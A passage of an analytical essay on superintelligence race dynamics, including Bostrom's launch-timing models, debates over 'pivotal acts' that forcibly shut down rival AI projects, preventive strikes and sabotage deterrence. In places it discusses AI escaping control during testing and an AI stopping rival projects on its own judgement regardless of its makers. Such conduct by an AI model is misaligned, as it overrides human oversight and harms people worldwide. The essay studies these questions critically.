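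Limits on the means people may use are a firmer answer. Balwit notes that some longtermists are deontologists, who think certain acts are wrong even when they would produce the best result. A rule against deliberately killing innocent people would forbid the president's attack however many future lives were at stake. The rule less clearly forbids launching a dangerous AI, because the developer does not intend anyone to die and can say that the rival's system would have put the same people at greater risk.

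## Counting only people alive now

On the impersonal view, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction justifies centuries of delay. But everyone now alive would die during those centuries. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, so on this view their deaths are the main harm of waiting. Launching an AI can then be justified even when it would be too dangerous to launch on the impersonal view.

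Bostrom, who argued for patience in *Astronomical Waste*, works out the case for haste in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's earlier notes on his 2014 book, records the point that the person-affecting view favours speed because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a heart patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have. The patient could die at once from the surgery but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that people controlled might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

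### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so the average person has roughly 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's annual chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007).

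If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If success raised people's 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be about 67 per cent.

The result does not show that a 96 per cent risk is acceptable. At a 90 per cent risk, launching raises average life expectancy to 140 years, but by far the most likely outcome is that everyone dies at once. The calculation also does not show whether waiting would be better than either option, and it depends heavily on a forecast about medicine. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

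### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage every year, while people go on dying at a rate of one in 40 a year. If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a success (1/1,400), p₀ is today's risk of catastrophe and r is the rate at which research lowers it. The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch is safe, times 1,400 years. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

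p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, r is 0.105 and p* is about 19 per cent. When the risk is 50 per cent, waiting a year lowers it by five percentage points, which is well worth a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch. When the risk is 10 per cent, waiting a year lowers it by only one point, which is less than the chance of dying first.

Bostrom's best delays for some other cases are:

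| Yearly cut in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| **1%** | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| **10%** | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and safety research is neither very slow nor very fast. Waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

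On the impersonal view, the engineers whose system carries a 10 per cent risk should wait two years for even a minuscule reduction in that risk. Under Bostrom's new formula, they should wait only if the risk would fall to about 5.5 per cent or less.

### What changes the best date

People may care less about years far in the future. If they discount each year by 3 per cent, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years to them now, and their present 40 years are worth 18. The limit on acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice then falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. Discounting makes a large difference when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best policy changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

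The prospect of a better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point, because it also makes surviving the launch more important. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, people who discount the future at 3 per cent a year should not launch immediately at a risk of death above 34 per cent if research is lowering that risk by 10 per cent a year.

Extra years may also be worth less to people who already expect many. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubles or ends immediately. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. The table applies the changes cumulatively and assumes that the risk falls by 10 per cent a year.

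| What the model counts | Risk today 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Years of life only** | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **Discounting at 3% a year** | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| **Life after launch twice as good** | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| **Extra years worth less and less** | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A lot of danger remains after these waits. In the last row, a developer whose chance of killing everyone starts at 50 per cent still has a 21 per cent chance of doing so if it launches on the best date.

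Many theories of public policy give extra weight to people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this makes the best launch date earlier, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. The opposite follows if a life is complete at about 70, because old people would then gain little from more years, while a failed launch would deprive the young of a full life. Bostrom replies that people undervalue late years because they associate age with illness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. Even without such a cure, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study were willing to give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

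### Riches or longer life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much danger is worth accepting for economic growth. In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends strongly on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The planner tolerates much more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

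An invented example shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6, and AI would make everyone ten times richer. If every doubling of income adds 0.7 to that value, a year will be worth 8.3, and the gamble is worth taking at any risk below 28 per cent. If the first doubling adds 0.5 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, a year will be worth 6.9 and the limit is 13 per cent. In this second case, no increase in income could raise the value of a year above 7 or the limit above 14 per cent.

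If AI also doubled everyone's remaining life, the two limits would rise to 64 and 57 per cent, so how people value money would hardly matter. The case for accepting very high risks therefore depends mainly on longer life, and a developer that expects AI to bring wealth but no cure for ageing has much less reason to accept such risks.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

Bostrom's later models separate building a superintelligence from deploying it widely. He assumes that safety improves fastest just after the system becomes available, because researchers can then study the system itself instead of weaker predecessors, and can use its abilities to help them. In one scenario, research lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year before the system is available, 70 per cent a year for the next three or four months, 25 per cent a year for one more year, and 5 per cent a year or less after that.

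Bostrom advises developing the system quickly and then pausing before launch, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that the risk today is 20 per cent and the system would normally be ready in ten years. By Bostrom's figures, developers should then pause for about four months once it is ready and launch at a risk of about 8 per cent. If they could have the system immediately, they should do so and pause for 1.3 years, launching at a risk of about 10 per cent. They would accept two more percentage points of risk to launch nine years sooner.

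Tests make the pause more useful. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so the test catches very risky systems but can't reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. In a scenario with five years to go, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and cut the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. Tests help only if decision-makers let the results change the launch date.

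The advice depends on the model's assumption that a catastrophe can happen only at launch. But a system capable of escaping human control might escape while researchers are testing it. If so, the early months of testing are the most dangerous as well as the most productive, and hurrying to reach them is harder to justify.

Bostrom also warns that pauses can go wrong. A pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. If hardware keeps improving during the pause, AI may advance suddenly afterward. A short moratorium could also become a permanent ban.

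A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would be a reason to wait longer. If the system were ready today at a risk of 50 per cent, the best pause would be 1.3 years, but it would be 6.3 years if the death rate before launch were already as low as Bostrom expects it to be afterwards. A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance of such a breakthrough, which matters a great deal to anyone with decades left to live. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason for delay, but noted that progress has been slow so far.

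### Future generations, and what the living want

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view need not be correct to be worth studying, since it could be one part of a more plausible view. He also said that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible people equally. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction.

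Habryka is right that the difference matters, because a little concern for the future changes the answer a lot. Another reader recalculated the first timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait before launch grows from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. They could still expect to live for another 1,008 years.

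It is less clear how much people care about those not yet born. Another reader pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. But Bostrom's result holds only if people are completely indifferent to everyone not yet born, and neither piece of evidence shows that.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made the related objection that a count of healthy years leaves out things living people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that the paper does consider love for children, which favours waiting, and that people also love their ageing parents, which favours hurrying. The paper concludes that the two roughly cancel out.

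In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström points out that this covers only affection among people now alive. Someone who hopes to have great-grandchildren has a reason to wait but no matching reason to launch sooner, because a launch cannot save ancestors who are already dead. Bostrom accepts that a wish for the world to continue needs a separate analysis, which the paper leaves for future work.

### Who takes the risk and who gains

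Bostrom's life expectancies are averages, and an average can rise while most people lose. Suppose only one person in ten received the new medicine and everyone else lived for the usual 40 years. A successful launch would then give people 176 years on average, and the now-or-never limit would be 77 per cent, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no benefit.

In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 90 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would then be as good as one with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first launch monstrous, and it is hard to see why the second is better, since it could leave no survivors. One could answer that the second is fairer because everyone shares the risk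 equally, but choosing the first launch's victims by lot would also give everyone an equal risk beforehand.

Some readers also thought Bostrom had left out the worst outcomes. The owners of an obedient superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else forever, which could be worse than death for those they ruled. Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but leaves such questions outside the paper.

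### The missing consent

Unlike a heart patient offered surgery, nobody could refuse the launch of a superintelligence. Häggström thinks requiring the consent of everyone on Earth would go too far, since that would amount to a ban, and instead asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Häggström also finds it shocking that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Kulveit had raised a similar point, that the surgery comparison leaves the patient's wishes to a planner. Bostrom replied in the forum discussion that analysing the trade-offs can inform a decision regardless of who ought to make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not justify a developer launching based on the calculation alone, just as a surgeon's correct estimate of the odds would not excuse operating on someone who had refused.

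Häggström also accuses Bostrom of presenting a case for speed while keeping the option to disown it as a mere exercise. The accusation is partly fair. The paper repeatedly limits itself to one moral view and recommends waiting for years in many high-risk cases. But its conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without that limit, and an executive could easily remember only the analogy.

### What a self-interested developer would risk

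Bostrom's formula can also be applied to one person. An old developer is more likely to die in any given year before the launch, so they lose more by waiting. The table uses the simplest timing model and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year. The 40-year row represents Bostrom's average person, and the other rows apply the same formula to people with more or less time left.

| Years left without superintelligence | Launch when the risk is down to | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | Best wait if it is 50% |
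|---|---|---|---|
| **60** | 13% | 4 years | 12.7 years |
| **40** | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| **20** | 32% | none | 4.3 years |
| **10** | 48% | none | 4 months |

A developer with ten years left would therefore accept a launch risk almost four times as high as someone with 60 years left would. Each is choosing correctly given their own interests, which differ, but the launch puts both of their lives at risk. Self-interest alone gives the old developer no reason to hesitate, though concern for grandchildren might, as Bostrom notes.

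Ambition has a similar effect when the medical gains are modest. If success would give everyone 60 years instead of 40, the public should accept a risk of up to 33 per cent, but a developer whose wealth and fame would make those years twice as good should accept up to 67 per cent. If success would bring 1,400 years, personal rewards make much less difference, because launching is already better than never launching at almost any level of risk.

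Häggström suspects that Anthropic's chief, Amodei, is driven more by glory and ambition than by money, and worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage him to press ahead. This judgement of his character rests largely on the heroic tone of one essay. The general concern does not depend on that judgement, because anyone who expects success to make them rich and celebrated has more to gain from a launch than the other people who share the danger.

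### A choice for everyone, with no rivals

Bostrom assumes that a single decision-maker can choose the launch date, though he says that nobody has that control. He analyzes when humanity should launch and does not model what competitors would do.

A developer that wants only a long life has little reason to race. If a rival's superintelligence is safe and its owner shares the medicine it produces, the developer will live just as long. In the terms of the 2013 race model, the developer's enmity is zero. It has reason to hurry only if it thinks the rival's system is more dangerous than its own, or expects the rival to keep the cures to itself.

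Glory is different, because only the winner gets it. Suppose a developer cares only about a great prize that it will lose if a rival launches first. Being overtaken is then as bad for it as dying, so the yearly rate of being overtaken, h, adds to its death rate. Extending Bostrom's formula in this way, the developer should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ + h)/(m₀ + h + r).

With no rivals and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, that figure is 19 per cent, about the same as for Bostrom's average person. If there is a 30 per cent chance each year that a rival will launch, it rises to 78 per cent. The figure depends almost entirely on the fear of losing the prize and hardly at all on the prize's size.

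Competition also undermines Bostrom's advice to pause before deployment. Bostrom writes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A leader that paused for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead long before the pause ended. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could instead agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest data centres were idle. But a developer can build AI quickly without anyone's cooperation, while a long pause before deployment requires its rivals to stop too. Competitors could therefore easily follow Bostrom's advice to hurry and ignore the advice to pause.

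## Hostile acts against rivals

In the race models discussed so far, competitors affect one another only by speeding up or slowing down. A developer could also attack its rivals' projects. The most ambitious such plan is a pivotal act, which is a single action, usually taken with the help of powerful AI, that ends the danger from every other AI project. The developer would build a safe system first and then use it to shut down everyone else's by force.

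Andrew Critch, who also estimated how many AI developers accept human extinction, wrote in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that he had heard dozens of people argue for such an act. At least a dozen of them were serious. He found it reassuring that the leading AI companies did not seem to agree with them.

### The argument in numbers

The expected-utility case for a pivotal act has four premises:

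1. Rivals will probably cause a catastrophe if nobody stops them.
2. Persuasion and regulation will probably fail to stop them.
3. The developer's own AI is safe enough to use.
4. The act can succeed, and its effects will last.

Suppose that rivals have a 62.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if left alone, and that regulation has a 20 per cent chance of stopping them in time. Waiting then gives a 50 per cent chance of a good future (1 − 0.8 × 0.625). Suppose also that the developer's AI has a 75 per cent chance of being safe, that a hostile act has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding if the AI is safe, and that catastrophe follows if the AI is unsafe or the act fails. Acting then gives a 60 per cent chance of a good future (0.75 × 0.8), so the developer should act.

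These figures are invented, and modest changes to them reverse the answer. Waiting would be the better choice if regulation had more than a 36 per cent chance of working, or if the developer's AI had less than a 62.5 per cent chance of being safe.

The last two premises are also hard to satisfy together. Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), quotes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act. If a system too weak to be dangerous could stop every other project, people could probably find a way to do it now without AI. A system strong enough to succeed is therefore strong enough to be dangerous, so a developer that makes success more likely also makes safety harder. Critch's impression was that Yudkowsky still favoured such an act, on the grounds that anything milder would let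 some other project destroy the world a few months later.

A reader of Critch's first post asked what the developer would do the day after such an act, when every government would regard it as an enemy and start rebuilding whatever it had destroyed. To stop them, the developer would have to defeat the world's armed forces and more or less become the government, and an AI that could do all this safely would be extremely hard to build. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, raises a similar doubt about states, pointing out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose the governments it wanted. An AI might be able to wreck civilisation but not to give its owner lasting control without unacceptable losses.

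### How the plan changes the race

Critch's main objection is that a company planning a pivotal act would have to keep that intention for years while employees came and went, and its rivals would probably find out. They would then fear for their property and perhaps their lives. Each would become more desperate to finish first, and some would plan a pivotal act of their own.

In the terms of the 2013 race model, the plan raises the rivals' enmity, because losing now means being shut down by force. Greater enmity can lead them to cut safety further.

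The intention also affects who joins the project, which needs people who will accept a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Critch expects these people to cooperate badly with outsiders. As the team grows, they will come to distrust one another too, since any new colleague with ordinary opinions might betray the plan. Once they have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, and they are also the people who would have to judge whether it was safe enough to use. Critch adds that a chief executive should be nervous about employing people who would break into other companies for the greater good, because they might do the same to their employer.

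Rivals' reactions can reverse the earlier result. Suppose they leave the developer with only an 80 per cent chance of reaching the point where it can act, and that failure means catastrophe. The plan gives a 48 per cent chance of a good future (0.8 × 0.6), which is worse than the 50 per cent from waiting. The developer should adopt the plan only if its chance of reaching that point is above 83 per cent. With the 80 per cent chance of success, the plan and waiting would be equally good if failure still left a 10 per cent chance of a good future.

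Another reader doubted that the intention matters much, because companies have so many other reasons to race. This reader also suggested that a well-designed AI might stop dangerous projects whatever its makers had planned, since it would not knowingly allow a disaster it could prevent. If so, rivals have reason to fear any company close to success, and its promise not to attack them would give them little protection.

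### Comparing the plan with regulation

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth replied that Critch had listed the problems with one strategy without comparing it with the other. Wentworth accepted that the intention would cause trouble, but he thought a developer acting alone was many times more likely to succeed than the world's governments were to act together, even after allowing for rivals' reactions. If waiting gives only a 5 per cent chance of a good future, the plan in the example is better as long as the developer has more than about an 8 per cent chance of getting far enough to act.

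Wentworth's evidence was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments had not banned it, even though people understand plagues and no giant industry depends on the research. He asked why governments would do better with AI, where the dangers are harder to see and the profits are enormous. One reply in the discussion was that a demonstration of AI's power to overthrow a government would alarm states more than a dangerous virus does. About a year later, Wentworth conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to stopping AI work and that his comment deserved to lose some credit, but he still did not expect a ban.

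Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, but does not want AI companies to plan the shutdown. Long before a company has an AI capable of a pivotal act, it will probably have other surprising systems it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in rules. In the follow-up post, he calls this a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies would each build part of a system for detecting and stopping rogue AI, so that no single organisation changed the world alone.

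Yudkowsky replied to the first post that this sounded impossible, and that Critch should try the much simpler task of getting gain-of-function research banned. Critch admitted that Yudkowsky might win a bet on that, but thought it unproductive to give up on governments. Yudkowsky replied to the follow-up that the process sounded less frightening than a pivotal act only because Critch had left it vague. He said that someone would have to monitor the world's computers and use force against countries that refused.

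Yudkowsky is right that the shared plan needs coercion too, but rivals have less reason to race against rules they helped write than against a company that plans to overpower them. The disagreement is mostly about the second premise, and Wentworth's confidence in it is based largely on one comparison with another field.

### An opportunity nobody planned

The blogger Scott Alexander, commenting on the same post, agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act is not necessarily a good idea. But he added that a company might discover, without having planned it, that it could disable every competing project. It should then conclude that others are close behind and that existing regulation has failed, since it did not stop the company itself. Alexander suggested a norm that well-meaning people in this position should disable the other projects. He thought the norm need not speed up the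 race, because malicious people would act anyway and well-meaning people should be equally happy for any one of them to go first.

The case for a hostile act against a rival is strongest when there is no time for any other response. In one reader's example, a developer's safe AI reports that a rival will finish an unsafe one tomorrow. No regulation could take effect by then, and it is hard to object to quietly stopping that one system. However, a real developer's only evidence of the danger would be its own AI's report, which would be no more trustworthy than the AI.

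A norm that everyone knows about also affects rivals much as a plan would. A rival cannot easily tell which companies are well-meaning, so if it expects all of them to seize the opportunity, it has nearly as much reason to hurry as before. Critch's worry about recruitment applies less to the norm, since a company does not have to hire people for an act it never intended to commit.

Alexander's larger concern was that a team might act with an AI that was not safe. He thought ordinary cost-benefit reasoning could deal with this unless teams were systematically biased. One reason to expect bias is that when several teams could act, the one most confident in its own AI will tend to go first, even if the others are right to hold back (the unilateralist's curse). A compromise suggested in the same discussion, to try persuading governments and keep force in reserve, has a similar weakness because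 the developer would decide when persuasion had failed. Another reader warned that the compromise could easily turn into the original plan.

### Why a state might attack first

States already have the means to attack one another's projects. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons for a rival to attack. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. If China's leaders believe this too, they should see an American project as a threat to their country's survival.

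To be decisive, the advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, which protects nuclear powers from conquest. The rival would also have to attack before the project was finished, because a decisive advantage would leave it unable to deter the United States afterwards. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but leaders might believe that a limited attack, perhaps without nuclear weapons, would lead only to a limited war. Advocates of racing give these leaders more reason to worry by talking openly about dominance. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that "robust military superiority" could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

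In one example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. It regards Chinese domination as no better than losing control, so it goes ahead.

The same project looks far worse to China, because it has a 90 per cent chance of leaving China under American domination and a 10 per cent chance of being controlled by nobody. If China also regards domination as no better than catastrophe, both outcomes are disasters, and any attack with some chance of success is better than waiting.

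A less extreme China would still have reason to attack. Suppose China values the present situation at 1, a catastrophe or all-out nuclear war at 0, and life under a controlled American superintelligence at v. Waiting is then worth 0.9v. If an attack would permanently end the project but has a probability w of causing all-out war, attacking is worth 1 − w, so China should attack if w is below 1 − 0.9v. The table gives this limit and the limit for a project that is more likely to escape control.

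| Value of life under the rival's superintelligence (v) | Highest risk of all-out war worth taking if the project has a 10% risk of catastrophe | If it has a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| **0 (no better than catastrophe)** | anything short of certain war | anything short of certain war |
| **0.5** | 55% | 75% |
| **0.9** | 19% | 55% |
| **1 (as good as the present)** | 10% | 50% |

The table implies that a state can make an attack on its project less attractive by making the project safer or by convincing rivals that they would live well if it won. But even a rival that does not fear American rule has a reason to attack a project that might kill everyone.

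Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might keep its project secret, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning to leave the American project alone. The race would then have to be very close, leaving the United States no lead to use for safety work. Mateusz doubts that even a good chance of winning would hold China back, since a state that expects to win might still attack to remove any chance of losing.

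Better security does not solve the problem, because rivals who cannot keep up cheaply by stealing the project's research have more reason to attack it. Concentrating the work in one well-guarded place also makes it easier to destroy in a single strike.

There is little direct evidence. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players in a game accept its premises about what AI can do and risk nothing by going to war, so real leaders would probably be more cautious.

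### Deterrence by sabotage

If rivals will attack any project that threatens to dominate them, the prospect of attack may be enough to stop anyone from starting such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang an AI entrepreneur.

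They start from the same dilemma as Katzke and Futerman. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. States will therefore act to disable the project before it is finished. They might begin with spying and secret sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort strike data centres or threaten something else the rival values. Because each state knows this, none dares to make an open bid for dominance. Unlike a pivotal act, this arrangement is meant to prevent anyone from winning.

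Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement the default because it needs no treaty. Attacking a large AI project is much easier than protecting one. Moving data centres deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. To maintain the arrangement, each side should know which acts will provoke which response, be able to see what is happening in the other's data centres, and build its own far from cities. Neither should try to make its projects invulnerable, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

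The proposal has several critics, some sympathetic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence promising because, unlike a race, it slows both sides down. They think it would be especially worth considering given strong evidence that a catastrophe or one state's domination was near. But they doubt it could do more than delay AI. A delay is worth less than a permanent stop, so it justifies less risk. In the example with v at 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, China should accept up to a 19 per cent risk of all-out war to end the American project for good. If there is an even chance that the United States will rebuild and finish anyway, the limit falls to about 10 per cent.

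Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also fear escalation. If projects became well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could enforce the arrangement only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Whether cyberattacks would work is also disputed. The responses that Rendall and colleagues cite include one by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which identifies changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

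Deterrence also depends on each state knowing what its rivals will tolerate. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect an attack if any rival thinks its project poses an unacceptable risk, so the most nervous rival sets the limit for everyone. That rival would have to judge a technology whose abilities existing tests measure badly, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Secret sabotage makes the limit even less clear, because AI training often goes wrong by itself, and a state that does not know its project was attacked cannot learn from the attack what its rivals will tolerate. In the long run, better algorithms may let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would leave no large data centres to threaten.

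Yudkowsky would use force for a different purpose, to uphold a worldwide ban. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and said nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of one to reduce the number of large training runs. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that states would break a treaty not backed by force. Katzke and Futerman, who see the race as a stag hunt, think force would rarely be necessary.

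### How likely is a war?

The October 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues is more cautious than *The Manhattan Trap* about predicting an attack. States have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. But most leaders have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That complacency makes them careless about losing control of AI, but also less likely to go to war over it. An attack might also fail to eliminate a rival's programme. These doubts suggest a fourth way a race might not lead to war, which is missing from Katzke and Futerman's list. A rival could understand the danger, expect to lose, and still decide that an attack was too risky or would not work.

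History offers some support for this. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, but Rendall and colleagues note that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think that states might do so again if the alternative were letting a rival gain a decisive advantage.

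A race could also cause a war that nobody planned. Racing would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but Rendall and colleagues are not sure all would keep that promise. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate launch decisions, and a weaker state that was falling behind might want something similar. Secret cyberattacks could also lead both sides to expect to win, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its forces. Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the most likely place for such a confrontation between China and the United States.

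Hostile acts could happen even if superintelligence does not deliver a decisive advantage. Some analysts fear that AI could find a country's missile submarines or build a nearly perfect missile defence, while others expect countermeasures to work. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack. Mateusz adds that if neither country can gain a decisive advantage, a race could leave both worse off, in a tense standoff with more powerful weapons than before.

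### Which threats are credible

Deterrence works only if the other side believes the threat. A state's threat to attack a rival's AI project is credible when the attack itself would be worthwhile, so the limits in the table above apply. If the limit is a 19 per cent chance of all-out war, a cyberattack with a 2 per cent chance of leading to war is a credible threat, while a missile strike with a 30 per cent chance is not. A state that protected its projects against cyberattack would leave its rival with only the missile strike to threaten. The state might then wrongly dismiss that threat as a bluff because it had underestimated how much its rival feared losing.

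The target must also believe that it will be safe if it complies. A state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to stop building.

A losing developer's threat to release an uncontrolled AI is different, because carrying it out would kill the developer too. The threat is credible only from a developer with an enmity above 1, and almost anyone would rather accept a rival's victory than die. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton expressing this preference about the chance that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

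A threat of nuclear retaliation can be credible even though retaliating gains a country little, partly because a country already in ruins has little left to lose. A developer that lost the race, by contrast, could still have a life to go back to. Governments can also arrange retaliation in advance, so that it no longer depends on what anyone wants at the time. A developer could in theory do the same, but it would have to convince its rival that it had done so, and a single false alarm could then kill everyone.

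Threatening to take a risk is much more believable than threatening certain destruction, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued about nuclear strategy. Suppose the leader is about to win safely, which is worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the laggard, while a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If the laggard hurries by abandoning most of its precautions, it has an even chance of overtaking, but its AI would then have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Hurrying is worth 0.65 to the laggard (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5), more than the 0.5 it gets by losing, so its threat to hurry is credible. If it did hurry, the leader's expected payoff would fall from 1 to 0.7.

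Both sides would do better with a bargain. If the leader gave up something worth 0.2 to each of them, it would keep 0.8 and the laggard would have 0.7. But the laggard would have to trust the leader to keep its promise after winning. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer need anyone's cooperation, so it might have no reason to. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake. They are more hopeful about verification, which doesn't change the payoffs but lets each side check that the other is holding back.

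## Should anyone act on such a calculation?

A developer could correctly calculate that launching first, or attacking a rival's project, has the highest expected utility. It would still need a reason to think it ought to maximize expected utility. The usual reason given is that people who choose in any other way are inconsistent.

### The consistency argument

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. If they have juice, they will pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for juice. They now have the drink they started with and three fewer pennies, and a trader could repeat the cycle until the person ran out of money. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

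Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines an attempt to get from money pumps to expected utility. It relies on four conditions:

- Completeness: a person can compare any two options, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, if the rest of the gamble is identical.
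- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, a person will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, but not when it is too large.

Mathematicians have proved that anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected utility. Money pumps exist against people who violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but nobody has found one against people who violate continuity.

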